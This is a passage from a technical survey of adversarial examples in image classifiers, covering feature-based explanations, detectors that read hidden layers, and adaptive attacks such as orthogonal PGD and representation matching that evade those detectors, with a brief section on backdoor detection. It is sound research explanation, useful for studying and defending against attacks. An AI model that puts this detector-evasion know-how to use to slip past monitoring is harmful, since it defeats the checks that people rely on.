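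For photographs, a diffusion model, which is a generative network that learns to remove noise from images, could stand in for the unknown manifold. Some defences "purify" an attacked image by adding random noise and letting the model remove it, which should bring the image back to the manifold. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) measured how far purified images were from the clean originals on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The distance was four to five times the attack's budget in Euclidean distance, and 10 to 26 times the budget in the maximum norm. Because a purified image may well look natural without matching the original, the distance an image moves during purification is a poor measure of how far the attack took it from the manifold.

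*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures a different distance, from an image to the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a given class. Across many networks, natural images of other things were only slightly closer to the "truck" set than random noise was. Real trucks look nothing like noise, so the set probably extends far beyond the manifold of real truck images. That would explain why attackers who leave the manifold so easily find inputs that the network mislabels.

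### Whether the perturbation is meaningless

The perturbation in an ordinary attack looks like noise to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether such perturbations only exploit an accident of one network's training or also have something to do with real trucks or airplanes. They checked whether a second network could learn anything useful from the perturbations.

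They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation δ of every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

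A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The linear score from the previous section would be such a feature if it predicted the label well on clean images.

Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They then used 100 steps of PGD with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 to change each training image until the network gave it a chosen wrong label, and stored the image under that label. For example, a picture that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", though it still plainly showed a dog. Every label in the new set looked wrong or random to a person. Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on clean, correctly labelled images.

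In one version, they chose the wrong label at random, and in the other, they always used the next class in the list. They repeated both on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

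Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is more remarkable than the 63.3% because the visible content of those training images is misleading. A network that learned from that content would label every dog as the next class and get almost every test image wrong. Ilyas and colleagues checked for this by scoring the same network against the shifted labels, and it reached only 16.2%. The network had learned mostly from the perturbations, and what it learned also worked on clean photographs.

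The attack must have added patterns that accompany cats in ordinary photographs and that people do not notice, because the new network could not have learned to recognise real cats from meaningless noise or from perturbations that exploited quirks of the first network. Such patterns also explain why adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, since networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the next-class set, the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that had learned most from that set.

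### The replies

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019, along with answers from Ilyas and colleagues.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, then trained a new network on only the 18,768 training images that the first had mislabelled, using the first network's wrong labels. The new network reached 49.7% on the clean test set. Even clothing pictures labelled by a digit classifier could train a new digit classifier to 91% accuracy. In Wallace's view, the first network's errors transfer what it has learned to the new one, and the results of Ilyas and colleagues are a special case of this.

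The experiments differ in where the information can come from. In Wallace's, the labels are the original network's predictions for the images, so they carry information about what that network learned. In the next-class experiment, a fixed rule sets the labels, and the original network can influence the training set only through the perturbations. Wallace's reply therefore does not show that those perturbations contain no useful information. Ilyas and colleagues answered that passing on features that work on clean images is exactly what they had claimed.

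A second possibility is that the perturbations contain faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with ten simple features that provably survive small perturbations. A linear classifier using only these features reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the random-label set, so visible features account for part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet result.) When trained on the next-class set, the classifier reached 6.8%, which is below chance, so the next-class result is the stronger evidence of the two.

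Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed attacks that teach a new network nothing useful. The method uses PGD on a combined loss:

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

Reducing the first term makes the attacked network $f$ choose the target label $t$. Reducing the second keeps ten other networks $f_i$ predicting the correct label $y$, which discourages any pattern that all the networks associate with the target. At a budget of 8/255, this attack still fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time. It fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

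Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both attacks:

| Attack used to build the training set | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's attack, the new network learned from the images' visible content rather than the perturbations. Even with ordinary PGD, it relied more on visible content than Ilyas and colleagues' network had, so how much a network learns from the perturbations depends on the set-up.

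Nakkiran also gives an example in which the data contain no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. A network trained on these data was robust after one pass, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel altered its answer on almost every test image.

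Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they write that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do, so removing a network's accidental errors would not eliminate them all. The evidence supports this view. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) goes too far in claiming that the features behind this sensitivity must be useful for predicting labels. Much of what ordinary PGD exploits is useful in this way, but what Nakkiran's attacks exploit is not.

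*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later disputed how general these features are. Li and colleagues built datasets that contained only robust or only non-robust features and trained several kinds of network on them, including self-supervised ones, which learn from images without labels. They then compared each network's accuracy with what it reached when trained on ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained with labels kept 88% of that accuracy with robust features and 65% with non-robust ones. A diffusion model kept 86% and 14%, and contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, kept 78% and 7%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. The comparison somewhat favours training with labels, since they extracted the features from networks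 trained that way. The main result of Ilyas and colleagues still holds, because these features do predict labels in clean photographs.

This is consistent with Stutz and colleagues' finding that ordinary attacks leave the manifold. Nakkiran suggests that each PGD step has a component along the manifold, which adds features of the target class, and a random component that leads away from it. The random component can make up nearly all of the perturbation's length while the component along the manifold is still large enough for another network to learn from. The combination of features is also unnatural, since the data may contain no dogs with a cat's invisible patterns, although dogs and those patterns occur separately.

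### Whether the hidden representation has to be unusual

An attacker can choose a perturbation for its effect on a hidden layer. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed a random training image until its representation in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network nearly matched that of a second, unrelated image. They set no perturbation budget, but the result still tended to look more like the first image than the second. A detector that read only that layer would receive a vector close to that of an ordinary image. When the researchers repeated this with an adversarially trained network, the changed images took on visible features of the second image.

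How far an attack can move a representation depends on the network and the layer. Engstrom and colleagues measure this as a ratio:

$$R(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\left[\max_{x'} \lVert f(x') - f(x_1) \rVert_2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1, x_2}\left[\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert_2\right]}$$

Here $f$ is the output of a layer. The numerator is the farthest that a small change to an image can move this output, and the denominator is the typical distance between the outputs for two unrelated images. A ratio near 1 means that a small change to an image can move the output about as far as replacing the image with another one. In the older networks AlexNet and VGG, the outputs of the first few layers were almost as hard to move as those of an adversarially trained network, but later layers were not robust.

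The ratio measures how far a representation can move, not whether it ends up somewhere unusual. An ordinary attack tries only to change the label and doesn't try to keep the hidden layers within their normal range, so a detector may be able to catch it. Other attacks produce more natural-looking representations. *NatADiff* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate images that fool a classifier, rather than perturbing existing photographs. In plots of their feature embeddings, these images form clusters between the natural images of the true class and those of the target class. A detector might be able to recognize these clusters, but natural images near a class boundary may lie in the same region.

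Of the four claims, only the broken link between features and label holds for every attack that fools an accurate classifier. This is true almost by definition, because the features the classifier relies on now indicate the wrong label. Many of these features are real patterns in the data when the attack is ordinary PGD, but with Nakkiran's attack they are peculiar to one network. On the simple images where researchers have measured density and distance from the manifold, ordinary gradient attacks produce low-density inputs that lie off the manifold, but attacks that search along the manifold do not. Attacks that ignore the hidden layers produce unusual hidden representations as a side effect, and an attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid producing them.

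## How detectors use hidden representations

An attack on a photograph of a truck barely changes the pixels, but it changes the classifier's output from "truck" to "airplane". Between the first layer and the last, the hidden representation must shift from resembling a truck's to resembling an airplane's, at least enough to change the label. The representation of a real airplane should resemble those of other airplanes at every layer. Detectors that read hidden layers look for this difference.

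In *Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers By Joint Statistical Testing*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) hypothesize that an attacked image should be typical of its true class and anomalous for the class that the classifier predicts. The image need not be rare among natural images as a whole, because the attacker made only a small change to a natural image.

The hypothesis is not guaranteed to hold. An airplane parked on a runway may have early-layer representations much like a truck's. With no perturbation budget, Ilyas and colleagues could also move a photograph's last hidden representation close to that of an unrelated image. The detectors below differ in what they measure and in whether they need attacked images for training.

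### Learning the difference from attacked images

The most direct method is to train a second network on the activations of the first. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small convolutional network to one layer of a 32-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. They froze the classifier's weights, made an attacked copy of every training image, and trained the small network to estimate the probability $p$ that an image had been attacked. Training minimised the cross-entropy loss

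$$-a \log p(h(x)) - (1-a)\log\left(1 - p(h(x))\right)$$

where $h(x)$ is the hidden representation and $a$ is 1 for attacked images and 0 for clean ones.

The detector was tested on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time for attacks that cut it below 10%. The maximum-norm budgets were only 1 to 4 levels out of 255, so the detector was picking up changes that people could not see. A middle layer worked best for most attacks, but a later layer worked best for DeepFool, which repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest class boundary.

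Metzen and colleagues suggest that the detector learns to recognise small movements away from the data manifold in the direction of a class boundary. This works only if attacks move images in fairly regular ways, and these regularities differ between attacks. On ten classes from ImageNet, a detector trained on the one-step gradient attack was right 89% of the time against that attack but 61% of the time against the Euclidean version of DeepFool. A detector trained on the maximum-norm version of DeepFool scored between 81% and 91% on all five attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, the detectors trained on DeepFool generalised poorly.

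Detectors trained on small perturbations could usually recognise larger ones, but those trained on large perturbations often missed smaller ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same problem in a similar detector, which also missed saliency-map attacks after training on the one-step attack.

A detector can miss an attack even when the hidden activations contain enough information to detect it. In one ImageNet experiment, Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on an iterative attack with a small limit on the Euclidean size of the perturbation, and it did no better than chance on that same attack. A detector trained on the attack with three times that limit recognised the smaller perturbations with 78% accuracy, so the activations did contain a usable difference that the first detector had not learned to use.

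Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of this detector. It caught 99% of simple attacks, but against a stronger attack their best version caught 81% while wrongly rejecting 28% of clean images. They concluded that testing a defence against weak attacks gives a biased view of it.

Later designs used more layers or simplified the activations. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) attached a separate small network to every hidden layer and combined their outputs. Average accuracy across four attacks was 92.74% on one dataset and 90.53% on another. SafetyNet rounds each ReLU activation to one of a few values and trains a classifier on the resulting code. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), this design is based on the expectation that attacked images produce different activation patterns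 in the late layers from clean images. The rounding also makes the detector harder to attack with gradients because, as Serban and colleagues note, the attacker must solve a discrete optimisation problem.

### Measuring distance from the training images

A detector can instead record where clean images lie in a hidden layer and measure how far a new image is from them. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, did this with a kernel density estimate at the last hidden layer:

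$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x) - h(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the predicted label and $X_t$ is the set of training images with that label. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution shrinks with distance. If $\sigma$ is 1, a training image at distance 1 adds 0.37 to the total, and one at distance 3 adds about 0.0001. The density is therefore low unless some training images with the predicted label are close by.

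When Feinman and colleagues attacked handwritten digits step by step, the density for the true class fell and the density for the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed at about the point where the label changed. This fits the idea of a path from one class to another, but it also shows how a density check can fail, since an attacked image that moves close enough to the wrong class will have a normal density there.

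The detector therefore uses a second measure, based on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units. It runs the same image through the network 50 times, with different units switched off each time, and calculates how much the class probabilities vary. High variance suggests that the network's prediction is uncertain.

The uncertainty and density measures partly compensate for each other. On CIFAR-10, one attack continued for many steps after the label had changed, which made the network very sure of the wrong answer. The network's uncertainty was higher than for the original image in only 4.0% of cases, but the density was lower in 98.8%. For an attack that stopped as soon as the label changed, uncertainty rose in 83.4% of cases and density fell in 76.4%. Serban and colleagues regard the dependence on dropout as a serious limitation, since many networks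 don't use it.

#### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two images can have the same density around them even if their neighbours are arranged very differently. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) propose measuring how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies the number of points inside it by about four. In a solid, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number by about eight. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is

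$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

If $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$, this equals $m$, so the sheet has an LID of 2 and the solid an LID of 3. In practice, the detector estimates LID from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours, in order of distance:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

In a made-up example with four neighbours, the estimate is about 1.7 if they lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and about 7.6 if they lie at 3, 3.4, 3.7 and 4. In the second case, no neighbour is close to the image and all four are at similar distances, as happens for a point off the surface containing the data.

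Ma and colleagues expect attacked images to have higher LID because, once an attack has moved an image off the manifold, its nearest neighbours may come from more than one class. In a two-dimensional illustration, they show a normal and an adversarial point with the same kernel density, number of neighbours within a fixed distance, and average distance to those neighbours. But the LID was about 1.5 for the normal point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

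The detector computes local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at each layer and feeds the results into logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights its inputs and adds them up. Random batches of 100 images, with 20 neighbours per image, were enough to separate clean from attacked images, so the detector doesn't have to search the whole training set. The difference in LID between clean and attacked images was larger in deeper layers.

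LID can fail as a detector even when the attacker doesn't try to lower it. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found it ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the adversarial examples came from a different network. They also reported limitations when they varied how confidently the classifier mislabeled the attacked images.

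#### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density and LID use ordinary distances, which weight every direction in the hidden layer equally. But clean images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each deviation relative to the usual variation in its direction.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the average hidden representation $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes together. The score of a new image is its squared distance to the closest class:

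$$d^2(x) = \min_c \, (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

(They use the negative of this quantity, so that a higher number means a more normal image.)

The method assumes that the representations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Lee and colleagues point out that if all classes also share the same covariance, the resulting class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. This makes the assumption plausible for networks that end in softmax but does not prove it. To check it, they assigned each CIFAR-10 image to the closest class and got about the same accuracy as the original network.

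In a made-up example, a layer has only two entries. The closest class, which is also the predicted class, has mean (0, 0), and its entries are uncorrelated, with variance 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second.

| Input | Representation | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0.05) | 1.00 | 1²/1 + 0.05²/0.01 = 1.25 |
| Attacked | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 1²/1 + 0.5²/0.01 = 26 |

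For a Gaussian distribution in two dimensions, 99% of clean inputs score below 9.21, so a detector that rejects anything above this threshold has a false positive rate of 1%. It accepts the clean input and rejects the attacked one. The attacked input is only 12% farther from the mean by ordinary distance, but it has moved five standard deviations in a direction where clean images hardly vary. Only about two clean inputs in a million would score above 26.

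The correction also lets an attack move an input farther from the mean without being detected in directions where clean images vary widely. An input at (3, 0) is far from the mean by ordinary distance, but it scores 9 and passes. Real layers have many more dimensions, and their activations are only approximately Gaussian, so a defender would normally set the threshold by scoring clean images that were not used to fit the means and covariance.

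Lee and colleagues repeat the calculation at several layers and add up the scores, with weights from logistic regression. Before scoring each image, they also change it slightly in the direction that makes it look more normal, which is the reverse of an attack. In a test of separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, the last layer alone caught about 55% of the house numbers at a 5% false positive rate. Using all the layers raised this to 91%, and also changing the images raised it to 96%.

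Because the score uses the closest class, it can miss a conflict between a layer and the final label. For example, if an attacked image of a truck still lies close to the average truck in an early layer, that layer's score is low even when the classifier outputs "airplane".

### Comparing the predicted class with the others

Raghuram and colleagues designed a detector to find exactly this conflict. At each layer, it finds the image's nearest neighbours among labelled clean images and counts how many belong to each class. It then compares the counts with those that are normal for images of a given class:

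$$T = \sum_{i} k_i \log \frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}$$

Here $k$ is the number of neighbours, $k_i$ is the number in class $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the normal share of class $i$. The statistic is zero if the counts match the normal shares exactly, and grows as they diverge.

Suppose images predicted to be airplanes normally have nine airplanes and one truck among their ten nearest neighbours, and real trucks normally have one airplane and nine trucks. An attacked truck, now labelled "airplane", has three airplanes and seven trucks. Its statistic is 10.3 when the detector compares it with normal airplanes and 1.5 when it compares it with normal trucks, which means its neighbours are unusual for an airplane but fairly ordinary for a truck.

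The detector converts each statistic into a p-value, the share of clean images of the relevant class with a statistic at least as large. To combine the layers, Raghuram and colleagues add the logarithms of the p-values, as in Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent tests. Several mildly unusual layers can then add up to a strong signal. (Neighbouring layers are not independent, since each is computed from the one before, so the total is better understood as a score than as a true probability.) The final score is the ratio

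$$S(x) = \frac{\max_{c \neq \hat{c}} \; q_{\text{true}}(c)}{q_{\text{pred}}(\hat{c})}$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the predicted class, $q_{\text{pred}}(\hat{c})$ is the combined p-value relative to clean images that the classifier puts in that class, and $q_{\text{true}}(c)$ is the combined p-value relative to clean images that really belong to class $c$.

For a clean image that the classifier labels correctly, the numerator should be small and the denominator large, so the score is low. An attacked image should have a large numerator and a small denominator, so its score is high. A clean image that the classifier gets wrong should score in between, with both p-values fairly large. When the detector rejects an image, it also takes the class with the highest $q_{\text{true}}$ as a guess at the correct label.

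Raghuram and colleagues drop the numerator for images of unfamiliar objects, because such images may not be typical of any class. Attacked images and other out-of-distribution images therefore need slightly different tests, even if the detector uses the same hidden layers for both.

Detectors can also use measurements other than neighbour counts. Raghuram and colleagues describe detectors that compare the classifier's output with the class probabilities implied by an inner layer, and others that record the normal range of correlations between activations in the same layer. Some of these measurements could replace the neighbour counts in their framework.

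### What the detectors need, and the original results

Only some detectors need attacked images for training, and most of those need them for only one step. Metzen et al.'s detector needs them for all of its training. The detectors of Feinman et al., Ma et al. and Lee et al. base their measurements on clean images, but use attacked images to train the logistic regression that combines those measurements. Ma et al. also train on images with random noise of the same size as the attack, so that the detector doesn't treat all noise as an attack. Raghuram et al.'s detector needs only labelled clean images, separate from those used to train the classifier.

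Using attacked images only to fit the logistic regression, which has few weights, probably makes the detector less dependent on one attack. Lee and colleagues report that their detector, tuned only on the one-step gradient attack, could also detect three more complex attacks.

The results below are for CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner attack in the last two rows searches for a small perturbation by minimising its size plus a penalty for failing to fool the classifier.

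| Detector | Attack | Result | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network (Metzen and colleagues) | Attacks that cut classifier accuracy below 30% | Over 80% accuracy | Not separated from missed attacks |
| Density and uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | Five attack variants together | AUROC 0.855 | No fixed threshold |
| LID, as tested by Lee and colleagues | Carlini–Wagner | 82.9% caught | 5% |
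| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | Carlini–Wagner | 95.8% caught | 5% |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable. Feinman and colleagues' detector had the harder task of separating attacked images from both noisy and clean ones. But four of their five CIFAR-10 attack variants used perturbations with an average Euclidean length between 2.1 and 3.5, more than four times the usual budget of 0.5. On the fifth, which had an average length of 0.48, the detector's AUROC was 0.811. Larger perturbations were not always easier to detect. The one-step attack had an average length of 2.74, but the detector's AUROC on it was only 0.722. With all five variants combined, the AUROC was 0.926 on handwritten digits and 0.902 on house numbers.

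These results come mostly from attacks that took no account of the detector, which Carlini and Wagner call zero-knowledge tests. Ma and colleagues say that they used attacks with default settings and did not look for the strongest version. Metzen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector, and detection fell close to chance. Later attacks had the same effect on many other detectors. Raghuram and colleagues included an attack designed for nearest-neighbour detectors, but the attacker had only partial knowledge of their detector. The figures in the table are best read as a historical record of how visible ordinary attacks are in the hidden layers.

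### Functional attribution

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (April 2026), Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani proposed a detector that makes small random changes to the classifier's weights and records how the loss on each image responds. They avoided reading the hidden layers because an attacker can try to fool the detectors above by imitating normal activations.

If the classifier recognises two airplanes by the same patterns, a change in the weights that weakens those patterns should raise the loss on both. If it labels an attacked truck "airplane" for some other reason, the loss on that image should rise and fall at different times. The detector needs a set of $n$ trusted clean images, $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and a series of slightly altered weights, $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$. In its simplest form, the score is the average correlation

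$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Corr}_t\Big(L(\theta_t, z_i, \hat{y}(z_i)),\; L(\theta_t, x, \hat{y}(x))\Big)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the label that the original classifier gives and the correlation runs over the altered weights $\theta_t$. A low score suggests an anomaly. The method that produces the altered weights combines noise with ordinary training steps and a pull towards the original weights, so the network stays close to the one under test.

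To detect adversarial examples, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a version that processes all the test images at once. It converts the correlations into distances, places the images on a map where similar ones are close together, and scores each test image by its average distance to the ten nearest trusted images. They tested it on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PGD | 0.982 |
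| AutoAttack | 0.972 |
| Square, which uses no gradients | 0.888 |
| One-step gradient attack | 0.880 |

These results are good, and the detector needs no attacked images for training. However, the results do not include a false positive rate, and the test conditions may have improved them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues think that examining all the images together works better partly because anomalous images resemble one another. A defender who receives one attacked photograph among thousands of clean ones would not have that advantage.

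Their theory also fits adversarial examples less well than backdoors, the paper's main subject. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone plants during training to make the network give a chosen answer. To remain unnoticed, it has to depend on combinations of weights that hardly affect clean images, so the losses on triggered and clean images respond to different changes in the weights. An ordinary adversarial example has no planted trigger, and Ilyas and colleagues found that PGD often exploits patterns that the classifier also uses on clean photographs. The theory therefore does not fully explain the high AUROC measured on PGD, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues call their evidence on adversarial examples preliminary.

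The method is also slow. Processing 12,000 images with 2,000 sets of altered weights took about 25 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, or 0.12 seconds per image. Most hidden-layer detectors need only one pass through the network. In tests on a backdoor, about 250 sets of weights worked nearly as well, which would reduce the time to roughly 0.015 seconds per image. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast hidden-layer detector first, then running their own method only on the images it flags.

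None of the four attacks used knowledge of the detector, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe no attempt to adapt them. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to make the loss on the attacked image vary in step with the losses on clean images of the target class. For the simple average score, the attacker could attempt this with gradient-based optimisation, because the score is computed from the losses of ordinary networks with slightly different weights.

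## How an attacker who knows the detector changes the attack

An attacker who knows about a detector has to meet two conditions with the same perturbation budget. The attacked image $x'$ must get the wrong label $t$, and its detector score $g(x')$ must stay below the threshold $\tau$:

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \epsilon, \qquad \hat{y}(x') = t, \qquad g(x') < \tau$$

A clean photograph of a truck usually passes the detector, but the classifier labels it correctly. Ordinary PGD changes the label but ignores the detector's score. Clipping keeps the image within the budget, but nobody knows how to move an image to the nearest one the detector accepts, because the accepted images form a set with a complicated shape in pixel space.

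### One loss for both goals

The obvious approach is to add the detector's score to the classifier's loss and run gradient descent on the sum:

$$\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon} \; L(\theta, x', t) + \lambda\, g(x')$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the detector's score counts in the attack. A hidden representation is a function of the pixels, so the attacker can compute the gradient of a hidden-layer score with respect to the pixels, just as they can for the loss.

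The Mahalanobis example from the previous section shows what the second term does. The hidden layer had two entries with variances 1 and 0.01, the detector rejected scores above 9.21, and the attacked input at (1, 0.5) scored 26. If the attacker leaves the first entry at 1, the detector accepts the input when

$$\frac{1^2}{1} + \frac{h_2^2}{0.01} < 9.21, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |h_2| < \sqrt{0.0821} \approx 0.29$$

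The attacker therefore has to reduce the movement in the second entry by about two fifths. The gradient of the score at (1, 0.5) is (2, 100), so the detector term penalizes a small increase in the second entry fifty times as much as the same increase in the first. The first entry does not have to shrink. With the second at 0.2, the first can be anywhere between −2.28 and 2.28. Whether any pixel changes can produce such values and still change the label depends on the classifier.

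The weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose. If $\lambda$ is too small, the image gets the wrong label but the detector rejects it. If $\lambda$ is too large, the search drives the Mahalanobis score down to 1 when 9 would have been enough, and the label never changes. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call this perturbation waste in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. They add that a weight suited to the end of the search may be wrong at the start, so in the worst case no single value works throughout.

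Carlini and Wagner merged the two goals differently. They gave the classifier an extra class for "attacked", with the score

$$(Z_D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j Z(x)_j$$

where $Z(x)_j$ is the classifier's raw score for class $j$, and $Z_D$ is the detector's raw output, which is positive when the detector rejects the image. Suppose the highest class score is 8. A detector output of 0.5 gives the extra class a score of 12, so it wins. An output of −0.5 gives it a score of 4, so it loses. An ordinary attack that makes the target label win in this enlarged classifier has fooled both networks. They chose this form because it is mostly linear. If part of a loss varies by several orders of magnitude, gradient descent works badly.

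### Alternating and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues do not use a weight to combine the classifier's loss with the detector's score. Each step of their attack lowers the classifier's loss if the image does not yet have the target label, and the detector's score if it does. The attack therefore uses no steps to make the classifier more certain of a label it already assigns.

Alternating steps can undo each other, because the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions. The second version of the attack removes the conflict by subtracting from one gradient its projection onto the other. For a step on the classifier, the direction becomes

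$$u = \nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla g}{\lVert \nabla g\rVert^2}\,\nabla g$$

A small step against $u$ lowers the loss and leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. For example, in an image with only two pixel values, where $\nabla L = (3, 4)$ and $\nabla g = (-2, 0)$, a step against $\nabla L$ would lower the first value and so raise the detector's score. The formula gives $u = (0, 4)$, which is 80% as long as $\nabla L$, and a step against it changes only the second value. If the two gradients were exactly opposite, $u$ would be zero.

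Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four published detectors that nobody had broken. They ran both versions against three, but only the orthogonal version against the steganalysis detector, which processes one image per second. For each attack, they picked a wrong label at random as the target. The table gives the share of attacks that made the classifier output the target label and passed the detector at a 5% false positive rate, using the more successful version where they ran both. The smaller budget, 0.01, is about 2.6 levels out of 255.

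| Detector | What it measures | Original evaluation, ε = 0.01 | New attack, ε = 0.01 | New attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Similarity of hidden activations to those of a planted pattern | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Activations of dense layers | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | Disagreement between two classifiers | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
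| Steganalysis | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

Dense Layer Analysis is the closest to the detectors of the previous section because it trains a second network on the activations of the first. At the usual budget of 8/255, the alternating attack succeeded 86.5% of the time, even with a threshold so strict that the detector rejected half of all clean images. The orthogonal version can do worse than the simple alternating one. Against this detector at the smaller budget, it succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 83% for the simple version.

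### Copying the representation of a natural image

An attacker can also ignore the detector's formula and copy a representation that the detector is bound to accept. The attacker picks a natural image $x_t$ that the classifier labels $t$ and the detector accepts, then uses PGD to minimise

$$\lVert h(x') - h(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

If the match at layer $h$ is exact, the later layers compute the same output for both images, so the attacked image gets the label $t$. A detector that reads only this layer also gives both images the same score. The attacker can therefore use one loss to change the label and evade the detector, and needs to know which layer the detector reads but not how it uses the values. Ilyas and colleagues could match a representation closely when the size of the perturbation was not limited, but within a perturbation budget the match is only approximate.

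Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, used this attack on a test that Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann published in 2019. The test reads the logits, the raw outputs of the last layer, rather than an inner layer. It adds random noise to the image many times and rejects the image if the noise tends to shift the logits towards another class. The test works well against standard attacks, for reasons that depend on the attack. PGD keeps raising the score of the wrong class, which makes the classifier abnormally confident, and noise lowers that confidence. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop just past the class boundary, where noise easily pushes the image back.

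An image with the logits of an ordinary airplane has neither problem. Tramèr and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 images by at most 8/255 per pixel so that their logits matched those of a natural image. This always fooled the classifier, and the test caught only 17% of the attacked images when it used one source of noise. When they also averaged the matching loss over random noise, the test caught none.

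### Detectors without a usable gradient

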